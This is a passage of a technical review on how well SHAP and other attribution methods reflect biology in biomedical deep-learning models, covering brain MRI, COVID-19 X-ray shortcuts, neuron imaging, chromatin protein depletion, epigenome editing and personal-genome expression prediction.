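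The researchers applied SHAP and five other explainers to a three-dimensional convolutional network, averaged the maps over test subjects, and compared them with a VBM analysis of 512 people from the same collection. The VBM analysis is a less independent reference than the meta-analysis, because an accidental link between a brain region and tau in the collection can affect both the network and the VBM results.

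The two analyses also differ in what they correct for. The VBM analysis adjusted for clinical diagnosis, age, scanner strength and scan site. The image network received none of this information, and the researchers relied on standard image processing and varied training data to limit scanner effects. If the network predicts abnormal tau from shrinkage that accompanies dementia in general, a heat map that accurately shows what the network used would differ from the VBM map, because adjusting for diagnosis removes much of that shrinkage. The researchers could test this by repeating VBM without adjusting for diagnosis and checking whether the agreement improves.

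#### From voxels to brain regions

Zahedipour, Saniee Abadeh and Shojaei (2026), in *Alzheimer’s disease prediction via an explainable CNN using genetic algorithm and SHAP*, argue that voxel scores alone are not clear enough and report results for named brain regions. They trained a network on scans from 70 people with Alzheimer's disease and 70 without it. Each scan measured 80 × 80 × 80 voxels, so DeepSHAP produced 512,000 scores per scan. Their method, GASHAP, uses a brain atlas to combine these into a score for each region. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate solutions, then produces a single mask of the regions that matter most.

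Regions can rank differently depending on whether an analyst sums or averages their voxel scores. If one region has 1,000 voxels that score 0.01 each and another has 100 that score 0.05 each, the first ranks higher by total (10 against 5), but the second ranks higher by average (0.05 against 0.01). Totals preserve additivity but favour large regions, so they could rank the hippocampus, a small structure that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, below a large region with weak scores.

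Zahedipour and colleagues then compared their regions with those from earlier studies. As with gene lists, a match is informative only if random masks match less well. The regions in the random masks should be similar in size and position to those being tested, because small scattered regions are a poor control for large neighbouring ones.

### COVID-19 networks that used text markers

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, reports a useful disagreement with experts. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Their training data often combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so a network could do well by recognising the source.

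DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data of this type. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image borders and the text markers that show the patient's left or right side. These maps would score low on overlap with a radiologist's annotations, yet they revealed a real fault in the networks.

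The maps alone could not establish this, because an explainer can highlight a marker for reasons unrelated to the network. A bright letter on a dark background differs greatly from most baselines, so any method that multiplies by that difference can give it a high score. The researchers therefore trained generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse, and looked at what changed. They also edited real X-rays, for example by swapping the text markers between images, and found that the predictions shifted.

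The same approach can distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model in other cases. Suppose a map highlights a text marker and ignores the lungs. The analyst can replace the marker with one from another image and separately replace the diseased part of the lungs with healthy tissue.

| Effect of changing the marker | Effect of changing the lungs | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | Little or none | The map is right, and the network relies on a shortcut |
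| Little or none | Prediction changes | The map is wrong |
| Prediction changes | Prediction changes | The network uses both, and the map missed the lungs |
| Little or none | Little or none | Either clue is enough without the other, or the network uses something else |

In the last case, changing both areas at once would distinguish the two possibilities. The edits have to look realistic, since a visible patch could itself change the prediction.

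#### Testing without the shortcut

Another check is to test the network on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the disease. Janizek's (2022) dissertation *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, which includes the COVID-19 paper, describes two earlier examples. A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had learned to recognise where an image came from, because pneumonia was more common in one system than in the other. A network that detected hip fractures had used information about the patient and the scanner. When researchers balanced the test set for these factors, the network did no better than chance.

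A shortcut of this kind can produce a respectable score. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 5% of 1,000 from another. A network that detects only which hospital an X-ray came from achieves an AUC of 0.75 on the combined images, where guessing would give 0.5. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5. Reporting the AUC separately for each hospital would therefore reveal the shortcut without a heat map.

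Testing a network at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. If the new hospital also uses one type of scanner for its sickest patients, a network that recognises the scanner can still do well. DeGrave and colleagues therefore argue that good results on outside data do not prove that a network uses signs of disease.

High overlap can be misleading too. Janizek points out that image networks may rely on complex patterns that scores for individual pixels describe poorly. For example, a network could recognise a scanner from the sharpness of the lung tissue. Its attribution map would cover the lungs and match a radiologist's outline, so an expert who checked only the location would approve it, even though the network had learned nothing about pneumonia.

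### Internal features in place of pixels

Park and colleagues tried to identify both the pattern a network had recognised and its location. In their study of Parkinson's disease, each image of neurons had three colour channels, showing nuclei, mitochondria (which supply energy) and lysosomes (which break down waste). The network learned to distinguish healthy neurons from those with three types of mutation. A simple classifier that used the network's internal values was 90.3% accurate.

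The network describes each location in a picture with 512 values. Park and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these values as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Some of these features responded to a single structure, such as the envelope around the nucleus, whereas a single original value often responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes.

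The evidence that each feature has one biological meaning comes largely from looking at real images that show where the feature is active and artificial images generated to activate it strongly. These examples can be persuasive even if the feature responds to something else in images that were not shown. A stricter test would have experts label the structures in randomly chosen images without knowing where the feature was active, then measure how much their labels overlap with the active regions.

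The version of the autoencoder used to interpret the images also failed to reproduce 72% of the variation in the network's internal values. A classifier trained on its features still reached 88.2% accuracy, so the features retained most of the information needed to tell the four groups apart. But that classifier may use different evidence from the original network, and interpreting the features would not reveal what the network does with the missing variation.

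Park and colleagues found more mutation-specific features in the autoencoder than among the original values. Part of that increase is expected, because they compared 3,866 active features with 512 values. The cells also came from a small number of donors, including only three healthy cell lines, so a feature that distinguishes a mutation may reflect other differences between the donors.

There is better evidence that the original network had learned some biology beyond its labels. Its internal values predicted the rate of cell death, which the researchers had measured with a fourth dye that the network never saw. In neurons with extra copies of the *SNCA* gene, these values explained up to 52% of the variation in that rate. This association with an independent measurement does not require anyone to judge whether a heat map looks right. However, it does not show which internal features carry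 the information, or whether the structures they respond to contribute to cell death.

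## Comparison with experiments that change the biology

Agreement with pathways, motifs or an expert's outline can show that a high-scoring feature is associated with a biological outcome. It usually takes an experiment to find out whether changing the feature would change the outcome. Biologists can destroy a protein, edit a chromatin mark or compare people whose DNA differs, then check whether the result fits the model's predictions and attributions.

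### Changing an input and changing a cell

SHAP replaces some of the values in a model's input and keeps the rest unchanged. In a cell, changing one part can affect everything that depends on it, including the model's other inputs.

Suppose the activity of every gene is five times the level of a certain chromatin mark. A network that learns this rule, $f = 5m$, predicts activity perfectly. At a gene where the mark has a level of 2, the prediction is 10, and with a baseline of zero the mark's SHAP value is also 10. The rule could hold for several reasons:

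| What happens in the cell | SHAP value of the mark | Activity after an experimenter removes the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The mark raises activity | 10 | 0 |
| Activity leaves the mark behind | 10 | 10 |
| Another protein controls both | 10 | 10 |

The network and its scores are the same in all three cases, and more data from undisturbed cells would not tell them apart.

A low SHAP value can also mislead. Suppose the mark does raise activity, an enzyme deposits the mark, and the network also receives the enzyme's level as an input. The network can predict activity from the mark alone, which gives the enzyme a SHAP value of zero. Setting the enzyme's level to zero in the input then leaves the mark at 2 and the prediction at 10, but destroying the enzyme in a cell would eventually remove the mark too, and activity would fall to zero.

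### Destroying proteins in stem cells

*Modelling transcription with explainable AI uncovers context-specific epigenetic gene regulation at promoters* (Chhatbar, Bird and Sanguinetti, 2025) compared SHAP values with experiments on mouse embryonic stem cells. The data came from three earlier studies that used degrons, tags that let a chemical trigger the rapid destruction of one protein. This speed lets researchers measure the first effects of losing the protein before the rest of the cell adjusts.

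The models were trained only on undisturbed cells. They used the amounts of several chromatin proteins and marks to predict how much RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that transcribes most genes, was on each gene. Each amount was an average over either the promoter (1,000 bases on each side of the gene's start) or the rest of the gene, so the input was a small table rather than an image. With three proteins or marks, it contained six numbers per gene. The models accounted for 85% to 95% of the variation in polymerase (R² of 0.85 to 0.95).

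Chhatbar and colleagues counted a gene as a direct target of a protein if destroying the protein had significantly changed the gene's transcription in the earlier studies. They drew 50 targets and 50 random non-targets from genes held out of training, averaged the protein's absolute SHAP values in each group, and repeated the draw 50 times. If SHAP finds the genes where a protein matters, the protein's average should be higher for its targets than for the non-targets.

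| Protein destroyed | Its usual role | Inputs that scored higher at its targets |
|---|---|---|
| RING1B | Represses genes | RING1B, its partner SUZ12, and H3K27me3, the mark that SUZ12's complex deposits |
| SET1A | Activates genes and adds the mark H3K4me3 | SET1A, ZC3H4 and H3K4me3 at promoters; ZC3H4 along the gene |
| ZC3H4 | Restricts transcription | The same as for SET1A |
| INTS11 | Helps to regulate polymerase near the start of genes | INTS11 and H3K4me3 at promoters |

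In every row, the destroyed protein was among the higher-scoring inputs. For RING1B, this held with three SHAP algorithms and for targets identified 2, 4, 8 and 24 hours after its destruction began. RING1B usually scored above SUZ12 and H3K27me3, which occur at many of the same genes. The exception was TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, which ranked H3K27me3 above RING1B for the 2-hour and 4-hour targets.

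H3K4me3 scored highly at both targets and non-targets in the RING1B analysis. When Chhatbar and colleagues retrained the models without it, R² fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, and RING1B still scored higher at its targets. They conclude that their approach does not rely heavily on H3K4me3. The RING1B result holds without the mark, but the original network may still have relied heavily on it, because a retrained network can get much of the same information from other inputs.

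#### SHAP values and protein levels

The higher scores could have a simpler explanation. Genes that carry more of a protein may be more likely to respond when it disappears. Inputs far from the background also tend to get larger absolute scores, as with the tall peaks in the fungal data. Suppose a linear model multiplies the RING1B level by −0.5. If targets are 4 units above the background and non-targets 1 unit above it, RING1B scores −2 at targets and −0.5 at non-targets, although the model is equally sensitive to it everywhere. A biologist could have picked out the same targets from the RING1B measurements alone.

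The linear-regression control does not rule this out. Chhatbar and colleagues fitted separate regressions to targets and non-targets, found no significant difference between the coefficients, and concluded that SHAP gave insights that the coefficients did not. A coefficient is a slope, whereas a SHAP value in a linear model is the slope multiplied by the input's distance from the background. In the example, both groups have a coefficient of −0.5, yet their SHAP values differ fourfold. We would expect similar coefficients if the two groups differed mainly in how much protein they carried. A fairer control would compare the neural network's SHAP values with those of a linear model.

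The paper's best evidence that SHAP adds something beyond the measured protein signal is a direct comparison of the two for SET1A, ZC3H4 and INTS11. Ranking genes by SHAP value consistently put a larger share of direct targets near the top than ranking them by measured signal. SHAP values also correlated more strongly with the size of the change in transcription. However, the SHAP ranking added up the scores of all three proteins, while the other ranking appears to have used only the signal of the destroyed protein. Adding up the three signals might have improved that ranking too. Chhatbar and colleagues report no comparison between SHAP and measured signal for RING1B.

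Their choice of background may also have widened the gap. They left direct targets out of the background to avoid leaking information, but this makes the background resemble the non-targets. Suppose that 28% of genes are targets, the highest share in their data, and that the average protein level is 3 in targets and 1 in non-targets. The average over all genes is then 1.56, and in a linear model with a slope of 1, a typical target scores 1.44 and a typical non-target −0.56. Leaving the targets out lowers the background average to 1, and the scores become 2 and 0. Choosing the background this way also requires the results of the experiment, so the scores do not come entirely from undisturbed cells.

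A stricter test would be to pair each target with a non-target that has the same amount of the protein and of polymerase. If the target still had the higher score, the difference would have to come from how the network combines the protein with its other inputs, which is what SHAP could add to a simple measurement.

#### Specificity and direction

The scores were not specific to the destroyed protein. ZC3H4 scored higher at SET1A's targets, and both proteins scored higher at INTS11's targets, which were taken from a different study. Chhatbar and colleagues suggest that the protein complexes containing ZC3H4 and INTS11 work together. Their strongest evidence is that destroying either protein changed the transcription of shared targets in very similar ways, a result that does not depend on SHAP. The SHAP pattern alone could arise if highly active promoters carry more of every protein. Genes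 that produce a lot of RNA may also be more likely to count as targets, because statistical tests detect changes in them more easily.

Two other proteins, DPY30 and RBBP5, belong to the complex that deposits H3K4me3. The researchers had expected them to matter, but neither scored highly. One possible reason is that the network also received the level of H3K4me3 itself, so these proteins added little information, as with the enzyme in the earlier example.

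Absolute SHAP values also don't show whether the network has learned the direction of each protein's effect on transcription. RING1B represses genes, so its signed score should be negative at genes whose transcription rises after it is destroyed. SET1A and ZC3H4 have opposite effects on the transcription of their shared targets, as experiments that destroyed each protein showed. But a network trained on undisturbed cells might give both proteins positive scores if both are abundant at active genes. Comparing the sign of each score with the direction of the change in transcription would test for this error.

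Chhatbar and colleagues write that SHAP values measure association rather than causation, whichever algorithm computes them. Their results support using SHAP to choose which proteins to study next, but do not show that it identifies causes better than simpler measurements.

### Editing a chromatin mark

Batra, Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the effect of CRISPR-Cas9-based epigenome editing*, trained and tested convolutional networks that predict gene expression in 13 types of human cell from an input that resembles an image. The input is a grid with a row for each of six histone marks and 401 columns, each covering 25 bases of the region around the start of a gene.

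They raised one mark at a time over about 150 bases, roughly the length of DNA wrapped around one group of histones, and recorded how the prediction changed. They did not use SHAP. One of the marks, H3K27ac, is an acetyl group on the histone H3 and is common at active genes. Adding it near the start of a gene almost doubled the gene's predicted expression, averaged over 500 genes.

The researchers tested the prediction in living cells with dCas9-p300, which combines p300, an enzyme that adds acetyl groups to histones, with a form of Cas9 that binds DNA without cutting it. A guide RNA directs this tool to a chosen position on the DNA. They tried at least five guides for each of eight genes in a human kidney cell line. With the best guide for each gene, expression of all eight rose, by between 3-fold and about 6,500-fold.

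The rises are in the predicted direction, but p300 also acetylates other parts of histones and other proteins. Extra H3K27ac may therefore not be the only cause, or even the main one.

The network also ranked genes well by the size of their change, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Much of this correlation could come from the genes' starting levels. If editing brings two genes to an expression of 600, one from 200 and the other from 1, the first rises 3-fold and the second 600-fold. A model that could only identify the nearly silent gene would rank the two correctly. Consistent with this, Batra and colleagues found larger rises in genes with low initial expression.

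Comparing guides for the same gene removes this advantage, because they all share the same starting level. The predictions were much less accurate in this comparison. Small shifts in position could change expression greatly. For example, two guides about 50 bases apart near the gene *C2CD4B* produced expression levels that differed 100-fold.

This failure does not prove that the network had learned a non-causal rule. Some guides may have worked better than others, and the researchers had to estimate how much H3K27ac each edit added and where. They also note that marks can result from gene activity, and that heavily edited genes may look unlike anything in the training data. Measuring all six marks after each edit and giving the network the new values would help separate these explanations. If the predictions then became accurate, the main error would be in the estimates of what each edit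 did.

In its assessment of *Predicting the effect of CRISPR-Cas9-based epigenome editing*, *eLife* calls the work "mostly solid" but asks for more comprehensive tests of the predicted effects. Tests in other cell types would also be useful. In *Predicting gene expression from histone marks using chromatin deep learning models*, Murphy, Askarova and colleagues (2024) studied seven marks in eleven cell types and found that none was consistently the best predictor of expression.

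### DNA differences between people

DNA allows a clearer test of causation because gene activity does not normally change the sequence. Changing a letter in a model's input closely matches changing that letter in a cell. People also differ naturally at millions of positions, so researchers can give a model each person's DNA and compare its predictions with that person's measured gene expression.

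In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested Enformer, then the leading model, on 839 people, using expression in the cerebral cortex. Enformer reads almost 200,000 bases around each gene. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with average expression across genes, but the correlation across people for the same gene averaged only 0.01 over 6,825 genes.

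Enformer's predictions were significantly correlated with measured expression for 598 genes, but for 195 of these (33%) the correlation was negative, so people predicted to have high expression tended to have low expression. For *GSTM3*, a typical example of this error, the correlation was −0.49. The model did better on *DDX11*, where the correlation was 0.85 and the predictions relied on the same variant that a separate statistical analysis had identified as the cause.

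Measurement noise cannot explain the errors in direction. The predictions of PrediXcan, a simple linear method trained on other people's DNA and gene expression, correlated positively with measured expression for every gene it predicted significantly. Its average correlation was 0.26 over 1,570 genes, compared with 0.02 for Enformer.

#### Faithful attributions of wrong predictions

Sasse and colleagues used in silico mutagenesis and gradients to trace the errors to individual variants. In 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants drove most of the differences in predicted expression between people. For genes where Enformer tended to predict higher expression in people whose measured expression was lower, almost all of these variants had predicted effects in the wrong direction, judging by their association with measured expression.

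Exact SHAP values would contain the same errors. Suppose the baseline differs from the input DNA sequence only at one variant. Every other position then scores zero, so by the efficiency axiom the variant's SHAP value is the difference between the two predictions. If the model predicts that the variant raises expression when it really lowers it, the SHAP value is positive, which correctly reflects the prediction but is the wrong sign for the variant's real effect.

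Most of the driving variants did not lie in short stretches of DNA with consistent attributions, as they would if the model had recognised a binding motif. An isolated high score is therefore weaker evidence of a real effect than one inside a clear motif, although the predicted direction of the effect can still be wrong inside a motif.

*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in four models, using data on 3,259 genes from 421 people. For each model, the correlations across people between predicted and measured expression centred near zero. For a given gene, the strength of this correlation was more consistent across models than its sign. The models could often identify that a gene had important variants without correctly predicting whether those variants would raise or lower its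 expression.

One likely reason is that these models learned from a single reference genome. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, note that such models are never trained on two versions of the same stretch of DNA. A model can learn what distinguishes an active gene from a silent one without learning the effect of changing a single DNA letter. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that most of the apparent accuracy of popular models comes from predicting whether genes are on or off.

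#### Newer models

AlphaGenome predicts whether a variant raises or lowers expression better than earlier models do, but it still makes many errors. Avsec and colleagues tested it on variants that statistical analysis had identified as probable causes of differences in expression. Its AUC for direction was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the previous best model, and 0.5 for guessing. Its strongest predictions are more reliable. When the researchers kept only the strongest predictions, with the cutoff set so that 90% of the predicted directions were correct, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and Borzoi 19%.

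Avsec and colleagues did not test AlphaGenome on whole personal genomes. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, did so for 300 genes in up to 50 tissues. The correlation between predicted and measured expression across people was positive for 72% of gene-tissue pairs, compared with 45% for Enformer. Many of these correlations may be too weak to matter, and Shen chose the genes to cover a range of difficulty, so the percentages may not apply to a typical gene. AlphaGenome still did worse overall than simple models trained on personal data.

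In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) also found that AlphaGenome was the best of the models trained without personal genomes, but its correlations across people were modest. For the immune gene *HLA-DQA1*, its correlation was −0.15. A model they trained on the DNA and gene expression of 50 people reached 0.74 for the same gene in new people. But none of the models was reliable for genes left out of this training, and training on up to 250 people did not help.

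*A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (Spiro, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit. Training on personal genomes corrected the direction for *GSTM3*, and the new model's attributions revealed a repressive motif that the probable causal variant disrupts. But what the model learned did not transfer to new genes. Spiro and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from identifying predictive variants rather than learning general rules of gene regulation.

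Training on people's genomes also brings back the problem of association, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. A model can then predict expression from a variant that has no effect itself but usually accompanies the causal one. This cannot happen with a model trained only on the reference genome, because its training data don't show which variants occur together. A correct prediction from a model trained on people's genomes is therefore weaker evidence that its high-scoring variant is the cause.

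Variants that are inherited together can also make a model look worse than it is. Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, tested Borzoi and AlphaGenome on variants associated with gene expression in blood. For variants within 3,000 bases of a gene's start, the models predicted the observed direction of the change in expression only 50% to 55% of the time. Many of these variants probably have no effect of their own and are just inherited with variants that do. Agreement was much better for variants that statistical analysis had identified as very likely to be causal, although there were few of them.

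### Testing features chosen by SHAP

Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome against experiments that measured which enhancers affect which genes. The experiments used CRISPR interference, which silences a stretch of DNA without cutting it. AlphaGenome came within 1% of the performance of a model trained specifically to link enhancers to genes, and adding a score based on AlphaGenome's input gradients improved that model. AlphaGenome underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers.

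This is encouraging for attributions on one-hot DNA, but the score came from gradients, not SHAP. Chhatbar and colleagues tested SHAP, but on a small table, and Batra and colleagues tested an image-like grid without SHAP. None of these experiments shows whether the genes or pixels that SHAP selects from an image network are more likely to be causes than other candidates.

A direct test on a gene grid would compare a list of genes with high SHAP values to a list of genes with low SHAP values but similar expression and similar differences between patients and controls. Without this matching, the high-scoring genes might do better only because they differ more between patients and controls. Before starting, the researchers would write down whether they expect silencing each gene to improve or worsen the outcome. They would then silence the genes one at a time in a suitable cell model, without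 knowing which list each gene came from.

The gene lists would have to be fairly long. If silencing had the expected effect for 8 of 20 high-scoring genes and 3 of 20 matched genes, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 8% of the time. With the same proportions in lists of 60 genes (24 and 9), that probability falls to about 0.2%.

A test on microscope images needs an outcome that does not depend on the network. Suppose SHAP highlights the mitochondria in diseased neurons, and a drug then changes the shape of the mitochondria. The network's prediction may change because the image has changed, even if the mitochondria have nothing to do with the disease. The researchers would need to measure an outcome such as how many neurons survive, and compare the drug with one that alters an equally visible structure to which SHAP gave a low score.
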